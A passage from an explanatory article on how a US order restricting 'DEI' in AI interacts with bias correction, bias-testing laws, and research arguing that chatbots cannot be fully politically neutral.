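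Other critics worry more that models learn bias against certain groups from their data. The order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as parts of DEI, along with the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation". Suppose a model has learned from its training text to write about non-binary people only as troubled. Its developers can leave the stereotype in place without making a political decision, but to correct it they must deliberately change how the model portrays a group. A ban on intentional encoding could therefore restrict the correction more than the original bias. Conservatives could reply that Gemini's pictures falsified history because of a correction of this kind.

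The law firm Baker Botts warned that state laws increasingly require companies to test AI for bias against demographic groups, while federal officials might treat the same tests as forbidden ideology. The Department of Energy, by contrast, requires its contractors to test for demographic bias.

Finally, some researchers think that no chatbot can be fully neutral. Brookings cites a 2025 study in which Stanford researchers argue that training data always contains some bias, that users add political signals of their own, and that a moderate position is also political. If they are right, an agency applying a strict test of results could find fault with any model it chose. The researchers suggest approximating neutrality, for example by presenting all reasonable viewpoints or labelling answers that are not neutral. Brookings also recommends that companies recruit raters from different political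 backgrounds and agree on a shared test that outsiders can run.
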